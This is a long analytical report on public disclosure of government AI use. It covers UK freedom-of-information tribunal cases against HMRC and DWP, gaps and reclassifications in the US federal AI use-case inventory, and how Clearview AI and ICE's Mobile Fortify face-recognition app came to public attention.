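The First-tier Tribunal allowed Elsbury's appeal on 2 August 2025. It found that HMRC had supplied no evidence for the harm it predicted. It also thought the refusal was itself harmful, because it encouraged claimants to believe that officials were using AI, perhaps without permission, and so discouraged honest companies from applying. Elsbury said that HMRC now challenged about 20% of claims, up from 2–5%, and that some small firms chose to repay relief of £5,000 to £10,000 rather than argue.

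Some of the tribunal's findings rest on weak evidence. It found that HMRC's letters "indicate" the use of AI, but nobody had analysed them systematically, and spelling and punctuation are poor clues. The Commissioner did not attend the hearing, and neither he nor HMRC challenged what Elsbury said. The tribunal also thought it plausible that distrust of HMRC had contributed to a fall in claims, from between 80,000 and 90,000 a year to 66,000 in 2022–23, but it could not separate that effect from the deterrence of fraud. These weaknesses do not affect the main point that HMRC had to justify its silence and failed to do so.

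The tribunal told HMRC to state, for each part of the request, whether it held the information, and then either to supply it or to give grounds for refusing. It did not order HMRC to say whether AI had rejected anyone's claim, though many people have read the decision that way. According to the law firm RPC's summary, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, the deadline was 18 September 2025 and the Commissioner chose not to appeal.

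In *AI in HMRC*, an article for the accountancy firm Crowe, Shirley (2025) states that the tribunal revealed HMRC had been using AI to assess and reject claims, but the tribunal made no such finding. Shirley then explains that AI wrote the paragraphs containing this statement, as a demonstration of what it can do. He criticises AI's mistakes without correcting this one, and later says in his own words that HMRC uses AI to write letters.

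Another accountancy firm, Azets, was more careful. Its *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* reports that HMRC's response included the R&D team in its AI roadmap, its plan for adopting the technology, but did not confirm whether the team used AI. Cattell (2025) gives the fullest account in *HMRC's plans for AI*, written for the accountants' professional body ICAS. Drawing on the Financial Times, she reports that HMRC said the team did not use generative AI on claims, but that some caseworkers may have done so without authority.

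The last two accounts are compatible, since a team can be included in a plan to use AI before it uses any. Most likely, HMRC was denying official use and could not rule out unofficial use. If so, Elsbury may have been right about some of the letters even though HMRC had no system to disclose. Neither a register nor a request for policies would reveal a caseworker's private use of a chatbot. To find it, HMRC would have to check its network records or ask its staff.

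The distinction between official and unofficial use is also becoming less useful. *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026) reports that HMRC has given staff these licences for Microsoft's assistant and was about to switch on AI agents. An official with a licence who drafts a letter in Copilot is using software that HMRC has approved, even if nobody has approved that particular use.

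HMRC has also been selective about what it keeps secret. It had argued that details of its technologies would show people how to evade its controls. Yet Cattell reports that at its 2025 stakeholder conference, HMRC described using machine learning to detect anomalies and using deep learning to produce risk scores. HMRC could reply that a general description reveals less than naming the team responsible for one tax relief. But Elsbury's first question was about purposes, which HMRC could have described in similarly general terms.

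### Information that costs too much to find

The Lotz case concerned how DWP selected people for a compulsory move from older benefits to Universal Credit. DWP moved claimants in batches and finished in December 2025. On 14 October 2024 Lotz asked what mechanism or formula decided who received a notice and when, what the criteria were, who set them, and whether the choice was random. The process may have used fixed rules with no machine learning, but the selection was automated and affected people's income.

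DWP gave three different answers over the next 21 months. First it said the information was already public, and sent links. The Commissioner disagreed, because the links covered when groups of claimants would move, not how DWP chose individuals. DWP then obtained further explanation from HMRC, sent it to Lotz in March 2025 and maintained that it held nothing else. The Commissioner accepted this in May, observing that Lotz had no evidence to the contrary, though requesters rarely have evidence of what is in a department's files.

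Lotz was the only party to attend the appeal hearing in April 2026. He persuaded the First-tier Tribunal to ask DWP directly whether it held the code that produced the list of claimants, the instructions given to the people who wrote it, or the criteria for each week's selection. DWP now replied that it held recorded information in every category, spread across three teams. One team was responsible for the code, another for the selection criteria, and the third for moving data in and out of the Universal Credit system.

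The third answer was that providing all this would cost too much. The £600 limit allows 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. DWP's staff had spent 26.5 hours, or £662.50: 4 hours working out where to look, 14 hours establishing that more than 100 tickets in their project-tracking software were relevant, 4.5 hours finding and reviewing three key documents, and 4 hours extracting information. DWP estimated that extracting the code in a usable and secure form would take another 70 hours. Lotz thought the estimate was inflated, but the tribunal calculated that even a fraction of those hours would exceed the limit.

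On 9 July 2026 the tribunal allowed Lotz's appeal because the Commissioner had been wrong about what DWP held. It also ruled that DWP did not have to release anything, so Lotz received no documents.

The cost limit is reasonably meant to keep officials from spending two weeks on one person's question instead of other work. But it favours departments that keep poor records. If DWP had written a two-page description of how it selected claimants, it could have sent that to Lotz in October 2024. A register entry would have served the same purpose, if the selection was in scope. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a request would exceed the limit, because only the department knows how its files are organised.

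A narrower request may get round this problem. The tribunal's questions went somewhat further than the original request, although Lotz agreed that they expressed what he wanted. Most of the estimated time was for the code. DWP has since identified the three documents most likely to contain the answers, so a new request for those alone should take much less searching. Lotz could not have made that request in 2024 because he did not know the documents existed.

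### Justified refusals and evasion

A refusal is easiest to defend when officials identify the harmful passages, explain how someone would misuse them and release the rest. DWP's secrecy about its cyber defences, which Hurfurt never disputed, meets that standard, but its refusal to release any of the five assessments in May 2022 does not. DWP later released most of one and parts of the other four, and nothing in the tribunal's decision suggests that those passages became safer to release after 2022.

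Evasion is harder to establish, because it depends on why officials acted as they did. Neither the Commissioner nor the tribunal found that anyone had deliberately avoided a duty in these disputes. DWP told Lotz that the information was public, then that it did not exist, and then that there was too much of it. Disorganisation could explain these changes as well as evasion could. The First-tier Tribunal found the relevant material scattered across several systems, and DWP's first reply probably came from someone who had not consulted all three teams.

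DWP's handling of its planned register entries comes closest to evasion. It knew it had a duty to publish, had confirmed which tools needed a record, and was using some of them. It had no timetable, and told the ICO that it wanted to choose when to publish. DWP blamed part of the delay on changes in government operations after the 2024 election, and checks on accuracy do take time, but neither reason explains why it would not release the tools' names.

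The effect on the requester is much the same whether a department is confused or evasive. All three appellants represented themselves, which saved legal fees but took time. The Commissioner had sided with the department in all three cases, and the tribunal found his decisions wrong in two of them. That is not his general error rate, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. But it shows the weakness of accepting a department's account of its own files when the requester has no way to contradict it. In the Lotz case, one set of written questions from the tribunal led DWP to change its answer.

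The legal right to ask still makes a difference. In a field experiment published in 2017, Ben Worthy, Peter John and Matia Vannoni sent some English parish councils a formal freedom of information request and others an informal request for the same information. The formal requests were more than twice as effective. Parish councils, the lowest tier of local government, are tiny and have no fraud models to protect, so the result is better evidence about getting a reply than about obtaining a contested document from DWP.

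Winning an appeal also does little for the next person who makes a request, because First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind later panels. In Hurfurt's case, the tribunal stressed that it was setting no precedent for DWP or anyone else. Someone who wants to know whether another HMRC team uses language models can cite Elsbury's victory, but HMRC may refuse again, and they would then have to start with an internal review.

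## The United States federal inventory of AI uses

The law requires American agencies, unlike British departments, to list their AI uses. The inventory began with an order that President Trump signed in December 2020, and two years later Congress wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026) that the Act requires inventories only through 2027. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues the detailed instructions, which have no end date.

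### What agencies must list

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the latest inventory. Each agency lists its "use cases", which are specific purposes for which it develops, buys or uses AI. The list includes uses still in development, pilots, working systems and, for one year, retired ones. Software from a supplier counts, as does AI inside a larger product, and an agency that is unsure should include the use. Each agency posts a spreadsheet on its website, and OMB combines the spreadsheets into one public file.

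The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't submit an inventory. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research, but they include research that already influences decisions about individuals. They can also keep all or part of an entry out of the public file for any reason that would let them refuse a freedom of information request, though they still report it to OMB. They aren't allowed to withhold an entry to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. Readers can't tell whether agencies follow this rule, because the public file doesn't show when an entry has been removed entirely.

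An agency must also decide whether each use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using those systems, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must answer nine extra questions in the inventory about testing, an impact assessment, the potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation.

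A lot therefore depends on the words "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The British test of significant influence is close to her suggestion. Under the American test, an agency can say that its caseworker relied mainly on the file and only partly on the score, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

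The federal personnel office has told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That seems reasonable for software that summarises applications, but much less reasonable for software that ranks them if nobody reads the ones ranked last.

### Counting the entries

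The public files contain 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Some articles give 1,757 for 2024, a count that covered 37 agencies according to *Federal AI use cases double in 2024, new report shows*. OMB's file probably grew afterwards as more entries came in. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports a 105% rise in 2025 from the lower figure, while FedScoop reports a rise of nearly 70% from the higher one.

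Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the total increase, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had started to report research it used to leave out. Definitions also changed. Agencies had to include every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024, according to GAO's audit of the tax agency, *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026).

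The starting count of 710 may also be too low. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), GAO counted about 1,200 uses at 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022. Its count may be higher because it saw entries that agencies did not publish.

Most entries are not for working systems. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private tally of OMB's 2025 file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. Pilots and deployed uses make up 41% of the total.

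### Following the same use from year to year

Das and colleagues wanted to know how agencies' descriptions of the same system changed, so they first had to work out which entries described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and 704 of the 2025 entries had none. The researchers began by linking entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or nearly so, which produced 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025. They gave every other possible pair a similarity score between 0 and 1:

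similarity = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

An algorithm then chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score within each agency. The first author reviewed the 186 most plausible pairs and accepted 170. One rejected pair was "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool". Their titles scored 0.51 and their descriptions 0.18, so although their bureaus were identical, the total was only 0.48, the minimum for review. An accepted pair, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", had a total only slightly higher, at 0.51, so the reviewer's judgement mattered more than the score in close cases.

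This gave 1,332 linked uses, or 62% of the 2024 entries. Only 150 uses could be followed through all three years. Some of the unlinked uses had presumably ended, while others may have been renamed too heavily to match. If agencies tend to rename a system when they rethink it, the linked entries understate how much changed.

In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the linked uses as affecting rights or safety, the categories that "high-impact" replaced. Of these, 228 became high-impact in 2025 and 44, about one in six, did not. Agencies put 16 of the 44 in a new intermediate class, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and the other 28 in "not high-impact". Another 13 uses that had been in neither category in 2024 became high-impact.

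Some of the 44 changes may be right, since an agency could have been too cautious in 2024. But agencies have to justify a classification only when they put a use in the intermediate class. They gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that they moved straight to "not high-impact", including all those at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

The written justifications are often weak too. Of the 110 entries in the 2025 inventory's intermediate class, 109 have a justification, but Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts. The Justice Department gave all 32 of its entries the same sentence, which merely restates that the output is not a principal basis for a significant decision. The Department of Homeland Security was more specific about an airport face-matching tool, which it described as optional for travellers. For several entries, the Energy Department wrote that the system is still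 in development and that nobody has determined its impact, which is a reason to wait rather than to rule out a high impact.

Identical wording might be fair for near-identical tools, and OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses, but it gives the reader no facts about any particular tool. Agencies also disagree about how to classify the same tool. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 file. The Bureau of Prisons did not classify it as high-impact, but the Office of Justice Programs did.

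### One reclassified entry

Changing how an AI use is classified can change which questions an agency must answer about it. In 2024 the Justice Department classified its use of LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching records about people, as rights-impacting. The department therefore had to state in the inventory whether it had completed an impact assessment. It left the answer blank, and anyone who knew the rules could see that the answer was required.

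In 2025, the department described the tool's outputs in the same words but moved it to the intermediate class, giving the standard sentence as the justification. The questions about an impact assessment, testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals therefore no longer applied. Leaving the impact assessment question blank had been an omission in 2024, but it was now correct. The department may have had good grounds for the change, but the entry does not include them, and someone who read only the 2025 file would not know that the question had ever applied.

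OMB also dropped questions for everyone. The form went from 10 fields in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. OMB removed questions about whether the AI could take a significant action without direct human involvement, how the agency told people it was using AI, whether they could opt out in favour of a human, and what the agency had done about differences in performance between demographic groups. It added questions about staff training and fail-safes, and a shorter form is easier to complete. But a person refused a benefit would probably ask several of the removed questions first.

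### Answers that disappeared

An agency can also stop answering a question. To separate this from changes in the rules, Das and colleagues compared only linked uses for which the agency had to answer the question in both 2024 and 2025. A gain is a question left blank in 2024 but answered in 2025, and a loss is the reverse.

| Question | Uses compared | Gains | Gains at Justice | Losses | Losses at VA |
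|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the use involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| What data did the agency use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does the system have security approval? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

The apparent modest progress in the overall figures is mostly the net result of one department starting to answer and another stopping. The figures are weaker evidence about safeguards, because agencies had to answer the questions on impact assessments, independent review, monitoring and appeals in both years for only 26 linked uses. For each of those questions, nine answers given in the first year were missing in the second.

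In 2024, for example, the VA listed the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, laboratory results and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model, and stated that the use involved no personally identifiable information. In 2025, it left all three questions blank. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA might still be taking the same care, but that the missing detail made her less confident that it was.

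Das and colleagues, citing later news coverage, report that the VA later completed its answers about risk management for most uses and moved the rest to categories that did not require them. Some of the blanks in OMB's file, which they downloaded in April 2026, may therefore have been answers that were late. The file does not distinguish these from answers that an agency does not intend to give.

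An agency's new inventory answers sometimes contradict its old ones. The Hurricane Score is a Homeland Security tool that can affect how strict the requirements are for people in immigration cases. In 2024, the department listed false positives and bias as risks and reported an established process for contesting the outcome. In 2025, it listed only false positives, removed country of origin from the list of demographic features, and said the law did not allow an appeal. It did not explain any of these changes. It retired the tool in July 2026.

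### Common tools, counted once per agency

Reporting on the most widely used AI has moved to a separate file. In 2024, each entry recorded whether the use was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025, each agency instead reported once whether it used commercial AI for any of 20 tasks, such as drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code or sorting email. Agencies must still give any high-impact use of a common tool its own entry.

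OMB's reason is that agencies can't practicably report every instance of AI in ordinary office software. That is reasonable, because an entry for every employee who summarises a report would make the other entries hard to find. The new file may also be a more complete record of which agencies use AI for which tasks. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%, partly because ticking a box is easier than writing an entry. Of the 45 agencies in the file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot.

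However, the file has no questions about what data these tools handle or who checks their output. The Energy Department's version, the *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, does at least give estimated numbers of licences. Elsbury might have learned from a British list of this kind that HMRC drafted documents with AI, but not whether the team handling research claims did so or whether anyone checked the letters.

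### Missing tools at the tax agency

Das and colleagues relied entirely on what agencies chose to publish, whereas GAO can read internal records and question officials. GAO's first broad review, in December 2023, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. Two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI. Someone reading only the published inventories could have spotted the blank fields, but probably not the false entries.

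The later audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, went further because the IRS keeps an internal inventory as well as contributing to the Treasury's public one. In December 2024, the public list had 49 IRS uses and the internal one had 107. By June 2025, the internal list had grown to 126. The IRS had marked 65 of these as sensitive or as exempt research, which left 61 that it could have published. Only 25 of those 61 appeared as individual entries in the Treasury's inventory in January 2026. IRS officials told GAO that the Treasury or the staff responsible for particular uses had asked to withhold some. Others may have been cancelled or moved to the new file for commercial tools.

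GAO then found that even the internal list was missing some AI. It omitted several contractor-supplied tools that gather information online to help the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit build cases. It also omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics. GAO reported the ID.me omission in June 2025, and the IRS then began adding two entries.

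The officials gave different explanations for these omissions. Those responsible for the ID.me contract said they had not known the company used AI. Criminal Investigation officials had found the 2024 rules unclear about commercial tools, and planned to submit seven more uses under the 2025 rules. They also said they might have left some out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. GAO replied that they could put a brief description in the main internal list and keep the details in a separate one. This is similar to the British option of a vaguer entry, except that even the brief description might stay inside the agency.

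More tools could be missing, because the agency's procurement staff had not searched its existing contracts for AI. An official told GAO that there were thousands of documents to examine. Staff doubted that a keyword search would find everything, since contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. But the IRS had already bought AI software that can search the full text of contracts, and had listed it in the inventory.

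The internal list also shows roughly how late entries arrive. The IRS did not add 43 uses to the list until 2023 or later, although it had started them before it first published an inventory in August 2022. In November 2022, it began work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, and it listed the tool two years and seven months later, in June 2025. These are delays in the agency's own knowledge, and publication adds to them. Officials blamed the delays on changing requirements and the time it took to explain them to staff.

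GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the internal entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage. One entry also covered three different uses. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to choose whom to audit for suspected noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks could differ between groups of taxpayers. The IRS disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. The published number of uses depends partly on what an agency counts as a separate use.

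Staff cuts made the data worse. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025, and officials said they would rather accept an entry with only a name, a contact and a unit than have staff report nothing. That is a sensible way to get more uses listed, but it leaves the entries with less detail. The agency accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and issued a clearer policy in February 2026.

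OMB no longer asks whether an AI tool makes decisions without prior human review, but in its audit, GAO found two fraud tools at the IRS that do. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the agency had flagged for possible identity theft. The other pauses a refund, which an employee then reviews.

### An agency with no inventory

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024. An outsider could have noticed this but could not have known whether the agency used any AI. GAO found that the SBA had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Officials said they had believed they had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023 because they had asked only within the chief information officer's office.

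In 2024, the Small Business Administration compiled a list of 21 AI uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell the Government Accountability Office why, or whether the agency had sent the list to the Office of Management and Budget, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. The agency's chief information officer also changed several times in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

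The Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and published its first inventory on 12 March 2026. The inventory lists seven uses, all early projects that do not yet involve end users. It omits the loan fraud tool, which the agency had discontinued by then. Someone who relied on the inventory would conclude that the SBA was only starting to experiment with AI, five years after it began using AI to look for fraud.

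The SBA accepted GAO's recommendation to document who is responsible for the inventory and how they should produce it, and a bill before Congress would require it to follow through. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, called for better classification of high-impact uses in September 2026. Nothing in GAO's account suggests deliberate evasion, though evasion is very difficult to prove when an agency keeps no record of why it failed to publish.

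### Auditors, readers and requesters

GAO's audit of the IRS had limits too. It took almost two years, from April 2024 to March 2026. GAO looked for missing tools by following up documents and interviewing the officials responsible, rather than by drawing a random sample of contracts or systems. It could therefore prove that the inventory was incomplete, but not estimate what share of the IRS's AI tools it listed. The IRS could not supply the total number of tools either, because it had not checked its own contracts.

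No other source covers AI use across the whole government as well as the inventory does. A census by outside researchers in 2020 found 157 uses at 64 of 142 agencies. The 2025 file lists 3,611 from 56 agencies, in a common format. To get the same information through information requests, someone would have to write to every agency. Many agencies have long backlogs, and one without a list would not have to make one. The replies would also arrive at different times and in different forms, so nobody could have compared them as Das and colleagues compared the inventory's entries. A reader who saw only one of the Justice Department's entries would not know that the department had used the same sentence 32 times.

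Information requests may also turn up fewer records as officials do more of their work with AI. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. When it does create records, agencies can destroy some of them as soon as they no longer need them. The prompts behind a decision could easily be gone by the time someone requests them.

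Information requests are more useful for filling particular gaps in the inventory. A veteran who wants to know what data the Care Assessment Needs Score uses can cite its 2025 entry and ask for the answers that the VA left blank. The VA would find it hard to argue that it does not have this information, or that releasing it would do harm, because it published the answers in 2024.

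## Face recognition in American policing and immigration enforcement

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and searches a database for the photographs with the most similar numbers. Detectives use it to identify suspects caught on camera, and immigration agents use it on people they stop in the street. People whose faces are searched may never find out.

Clearview AI spread through American police forces before the federal inventory existed. Most of its users worked for cities and counties, which the inventory does not cover. The Department of Homeland Security already had to list its AI when Mobile Fortify, a phone app for immigration agents, arrived.

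### How outsiders found Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without permission and let police search them. It offered officers free trials, and a detective could sign up with a work email address. Because the trials were free, there was no contract for a manager to approve or a reporter to find. The New York Police Department (NYPD) began a trial in December 2018, according to emails it released in 2021 after a records request.

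Clearview came to light through information requests about face recognition in general. In 2019 Freddy Martinez, of the campaign group Open the Government, was working with the records website MuckRock to send such requests to police forces around the country. Atlanta's police sent back Clearview's sales material and a legal memo written for the company, in which a former US solicitor general assured police that they could lawfully use the product. The file reached Kashmir Hill, a reporter at the New York Times. When she asked officers to search for her face, Clearview noticed, and its staff contacted some of the officers to ask whether they were talking to the press.

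Hill's article appeared in January 2020, 13 months after the New York trial began. Clearview told her that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the product in the previous year. The requesters had uncovered the product by asking a broad question, without naming it. They were also lucky, because another city's records officer might have withheld the memo, which Clearview's lawyer had marked as confidential.

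### Searches that managers did not know about

In April 2021 BuzzFeed News published an analysis of leaked data on who had used Clearview up to February 2020. The data included people at 1,803 publicly funded agencies, and the reporters contacted every agency. 335 confirmed that employees had used or tried the software, 210 denied it, 97 declined to comment and 1,161 did not reply. Some officials first denied any use, then checked and found that officers had signed up without telling anyone.

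Two months later GAO reported the same problem in federal agencies. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) covered 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen had used non-federal face recognition systems in criminal investigations, and 13 of them did not know which of these systems their employees used. One agency told GAO that its employees used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. Of the 14, only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, knew which systems its employees used.

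GAO's survey probably missed some use because it relied on the agencies' answers. BuzzFeed News compared the survey with its leaked data and found that five agencies had told GAO they did not use Clearview, although the data listed searches by their employees. The five included the Capitol Police and the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators.

A law requiring those 13 agencies to publish a register would not have helped much on its own, because even an honest official would have left out Clearview without knowing that staff used it. The agency would first have had to block unapproved services on its network or ask its staff what they used, as the one in GAO's review eventually did. Clearview had a log of its users and their searches, which is why the leak was so informative. A law requiring suppliers to report their police customers would have revealed the free trials that the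 agencies missed.

### Piecing together police use now

The United States still has no national register of face recognition in local policing. The closest substitute is the Atlas of Surveillance, a searchable map that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compiles with students at the University of Nevada, Reno. They work from news stories, public records and other open sources, so the map is more reliable when it lists a tool for a force than when it lists none. It also does not record individual searches. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations involving face recognition from police in 15 states. It found that officers often concealed the technology in their reports, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means".

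Federal use is easier to follow because agencies publish an inventory and their contracts. According to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, Clearview now claims a database of more than 70 billion photographs. ICE gave it a contract worth up to $9.2 million in September 2025, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) signed one for $225,000 in February 2026. Homeland Security lists more than 25 uses of face capture or recognition, 22 of them at these two agencies.

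In February 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that the department had initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). ICE was the only agency in GAO's review that knew what its staff were using, so knowing about a tool did not ensure that it was listed.

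### Mobile Fortify, from first use to the inventory

Mobile Fortify is an app that CBP developed and ICE officers carry on their work phones. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check people entering and leaving the country. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app searches the department's main fingerprint database. A match can return a name, date of birth, possible citizenship status and family relationships.

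The app became operational on 20 May 2025, according to ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. The public first heard of it on 26 June, from 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. The technology news site had seen internal emails, including one ICE had sent to everyone in its deportation branch. On 31 October, the site reported on a privacy document it had obtained through a freedom of information request. DHS added the app to its inventory on 28 January 2026.

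| Route | Date | Days after first use | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked emails | 26 June 2025 | 37 | The app's name, its purpose and its use in the field |
| Information request | 31 October 2025 | 164 | Storage for 15 years, scans of citizens, no chance to decline |
| Inventory | 28 January 2026 | 253 | Start date, supplier, unfinished safeguards |

The inventory therefore listed Mobile Fortify 216 days after the leak. Part of the delay was the normal wait for an annual list, and a record government shutdown delayed many agencies' lists that winter. But the department had also published a version in July 2025, when the app was about two months old and already in the news. That version did not include the app, which FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counts among the later additions.

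The figure of 37 days depends on the official start date. Illinois and Chicago, which are suing the department, put the launch at around June, in which case the app leaked even sooner after launch. 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App* reports that a congressional committee complained that agents had the app while it was still in beta testing, so some trials may have come earlier.

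Leaks can't be expected to work this quickly in general. Thousands of people could pass on an email sent to the whole deportation branch, and videos of agents pointing phones at people's faces were circulating online. A scoring model that a few analysts run in an office would leave reporters with much less evidence. ICE's language translation tool attracted less attention. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department listed the tool as not yet deployed in January 2026, then revealed in July that ICE had been using it in immigration interviews since June 2025.

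The inventory added facts that 404 Media's reporting had not established. It contained the first official confirmation that the face matching relies on technology from the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Because the department classed the app as high-impact, it had to answer extra questions about safeguards. Eight months after officers began using the app, ICE wrote that testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process were all "in-progress". ICE had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models itself, and referred readers to CBP's entry for details.

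The deadline for these safeguards was 3 April 2026, but the department did not publish its update until July. Between April and July, a person scanned by an agent could not tell from the inventory whether the app met the rules, had a waiver or was breaking them.

### What the privacy document contained

The document 404 Media obtained is a privacy threshold analysis, a short internal form that officials complete to decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy assessment. Officials completed this one in February 2025, about three months before the app's official start date. It reveals more than the inventory entry does. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that CBP stores every photograph and fingerprint for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match nobody. Officers do not have to give notice, and people cannot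 decline.

Privacy officers at both agencies concluded in the form that the app required a privacy impact assessment and a public notice about its records. Agencies normally publish these documents, and if they had done so before May, the public would have learned about Mobile Fortify before anyone used it. ICE has not issued a separate assessment for the app and relies instead on one from 2019 for an existing enforcement database. Biometric Update objects that the 2019 assessment covers biometric checks on people ICE already knows, whereas the app is meant to identify strangers. The objection seems right, though a court would have to decide whether ICE broke the law.

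A second request to CBP produced a form for a similar app meant for local police. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) explains that the app would check a face against more than 250 million government records. It would then show the officer an instruction either not to detain the person or to contact ICE with a reference code. ICE could offer the app to the 1,220 state and local agencies that have agreements with ICE to help enforce immigration law.

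The form gives a launch date of 24 September 2025. The public learned of what appears to be the same app 41 days later, on 4 November, under the name Mobile Identify, and CBP's version disappeared from Google's app store soon afterwards. The form became public in June 2026, 254 days after the launch date. 404 Media could not establish whether ICE had given the app to any police force, so neither figure is a firm measure of how long discovery took.

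In both cases the request took longer than the first report but gave the public much more detail. When two agencies share a system, a requester can ask both, and it may also have helped to ask CBP, which held the forms because it built the apps, instead of relying on ICE.

### Evidence from the courts

Other requesters have had to sue. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a request and then a court complaint for records on how often agents use the app, which databases it searches and what rules apply. ACLU NorCal, a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, asked the immigration agencies in November 2025 for their policies on people who film agents, and more than six months later it had received no documents.

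Lawsuits about agents' conduct have revealed more than these suits over records. In a complaint filed on 12 January 2026, Illinois and Chicago alleged that the department had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. According to the complaint, agents handcuffed a Chicago man who said he was a citizen but had no identification, put him in an unmarked vehicle, scanned his face, confirmed his citizenship and let him go. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* also recounts the allegation that by 14 February 2025 the department had withdrawn a directive requiring bias testing and oversight of face recognition. These are claims by one side, though an ICE official has since put the number of uses above 200,000, according to people who heard him speak at a conference.

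Sworn testimony is stronger evidence because the witness has to answer questions about what happened. WIRED reported that an immigration agent in Oregon testified that he had photographed a woman in custody twice with his face recognition app and got two different identities. One such case is little evidence of the app's error rate, but the inventory entry doesn't give an error rate.

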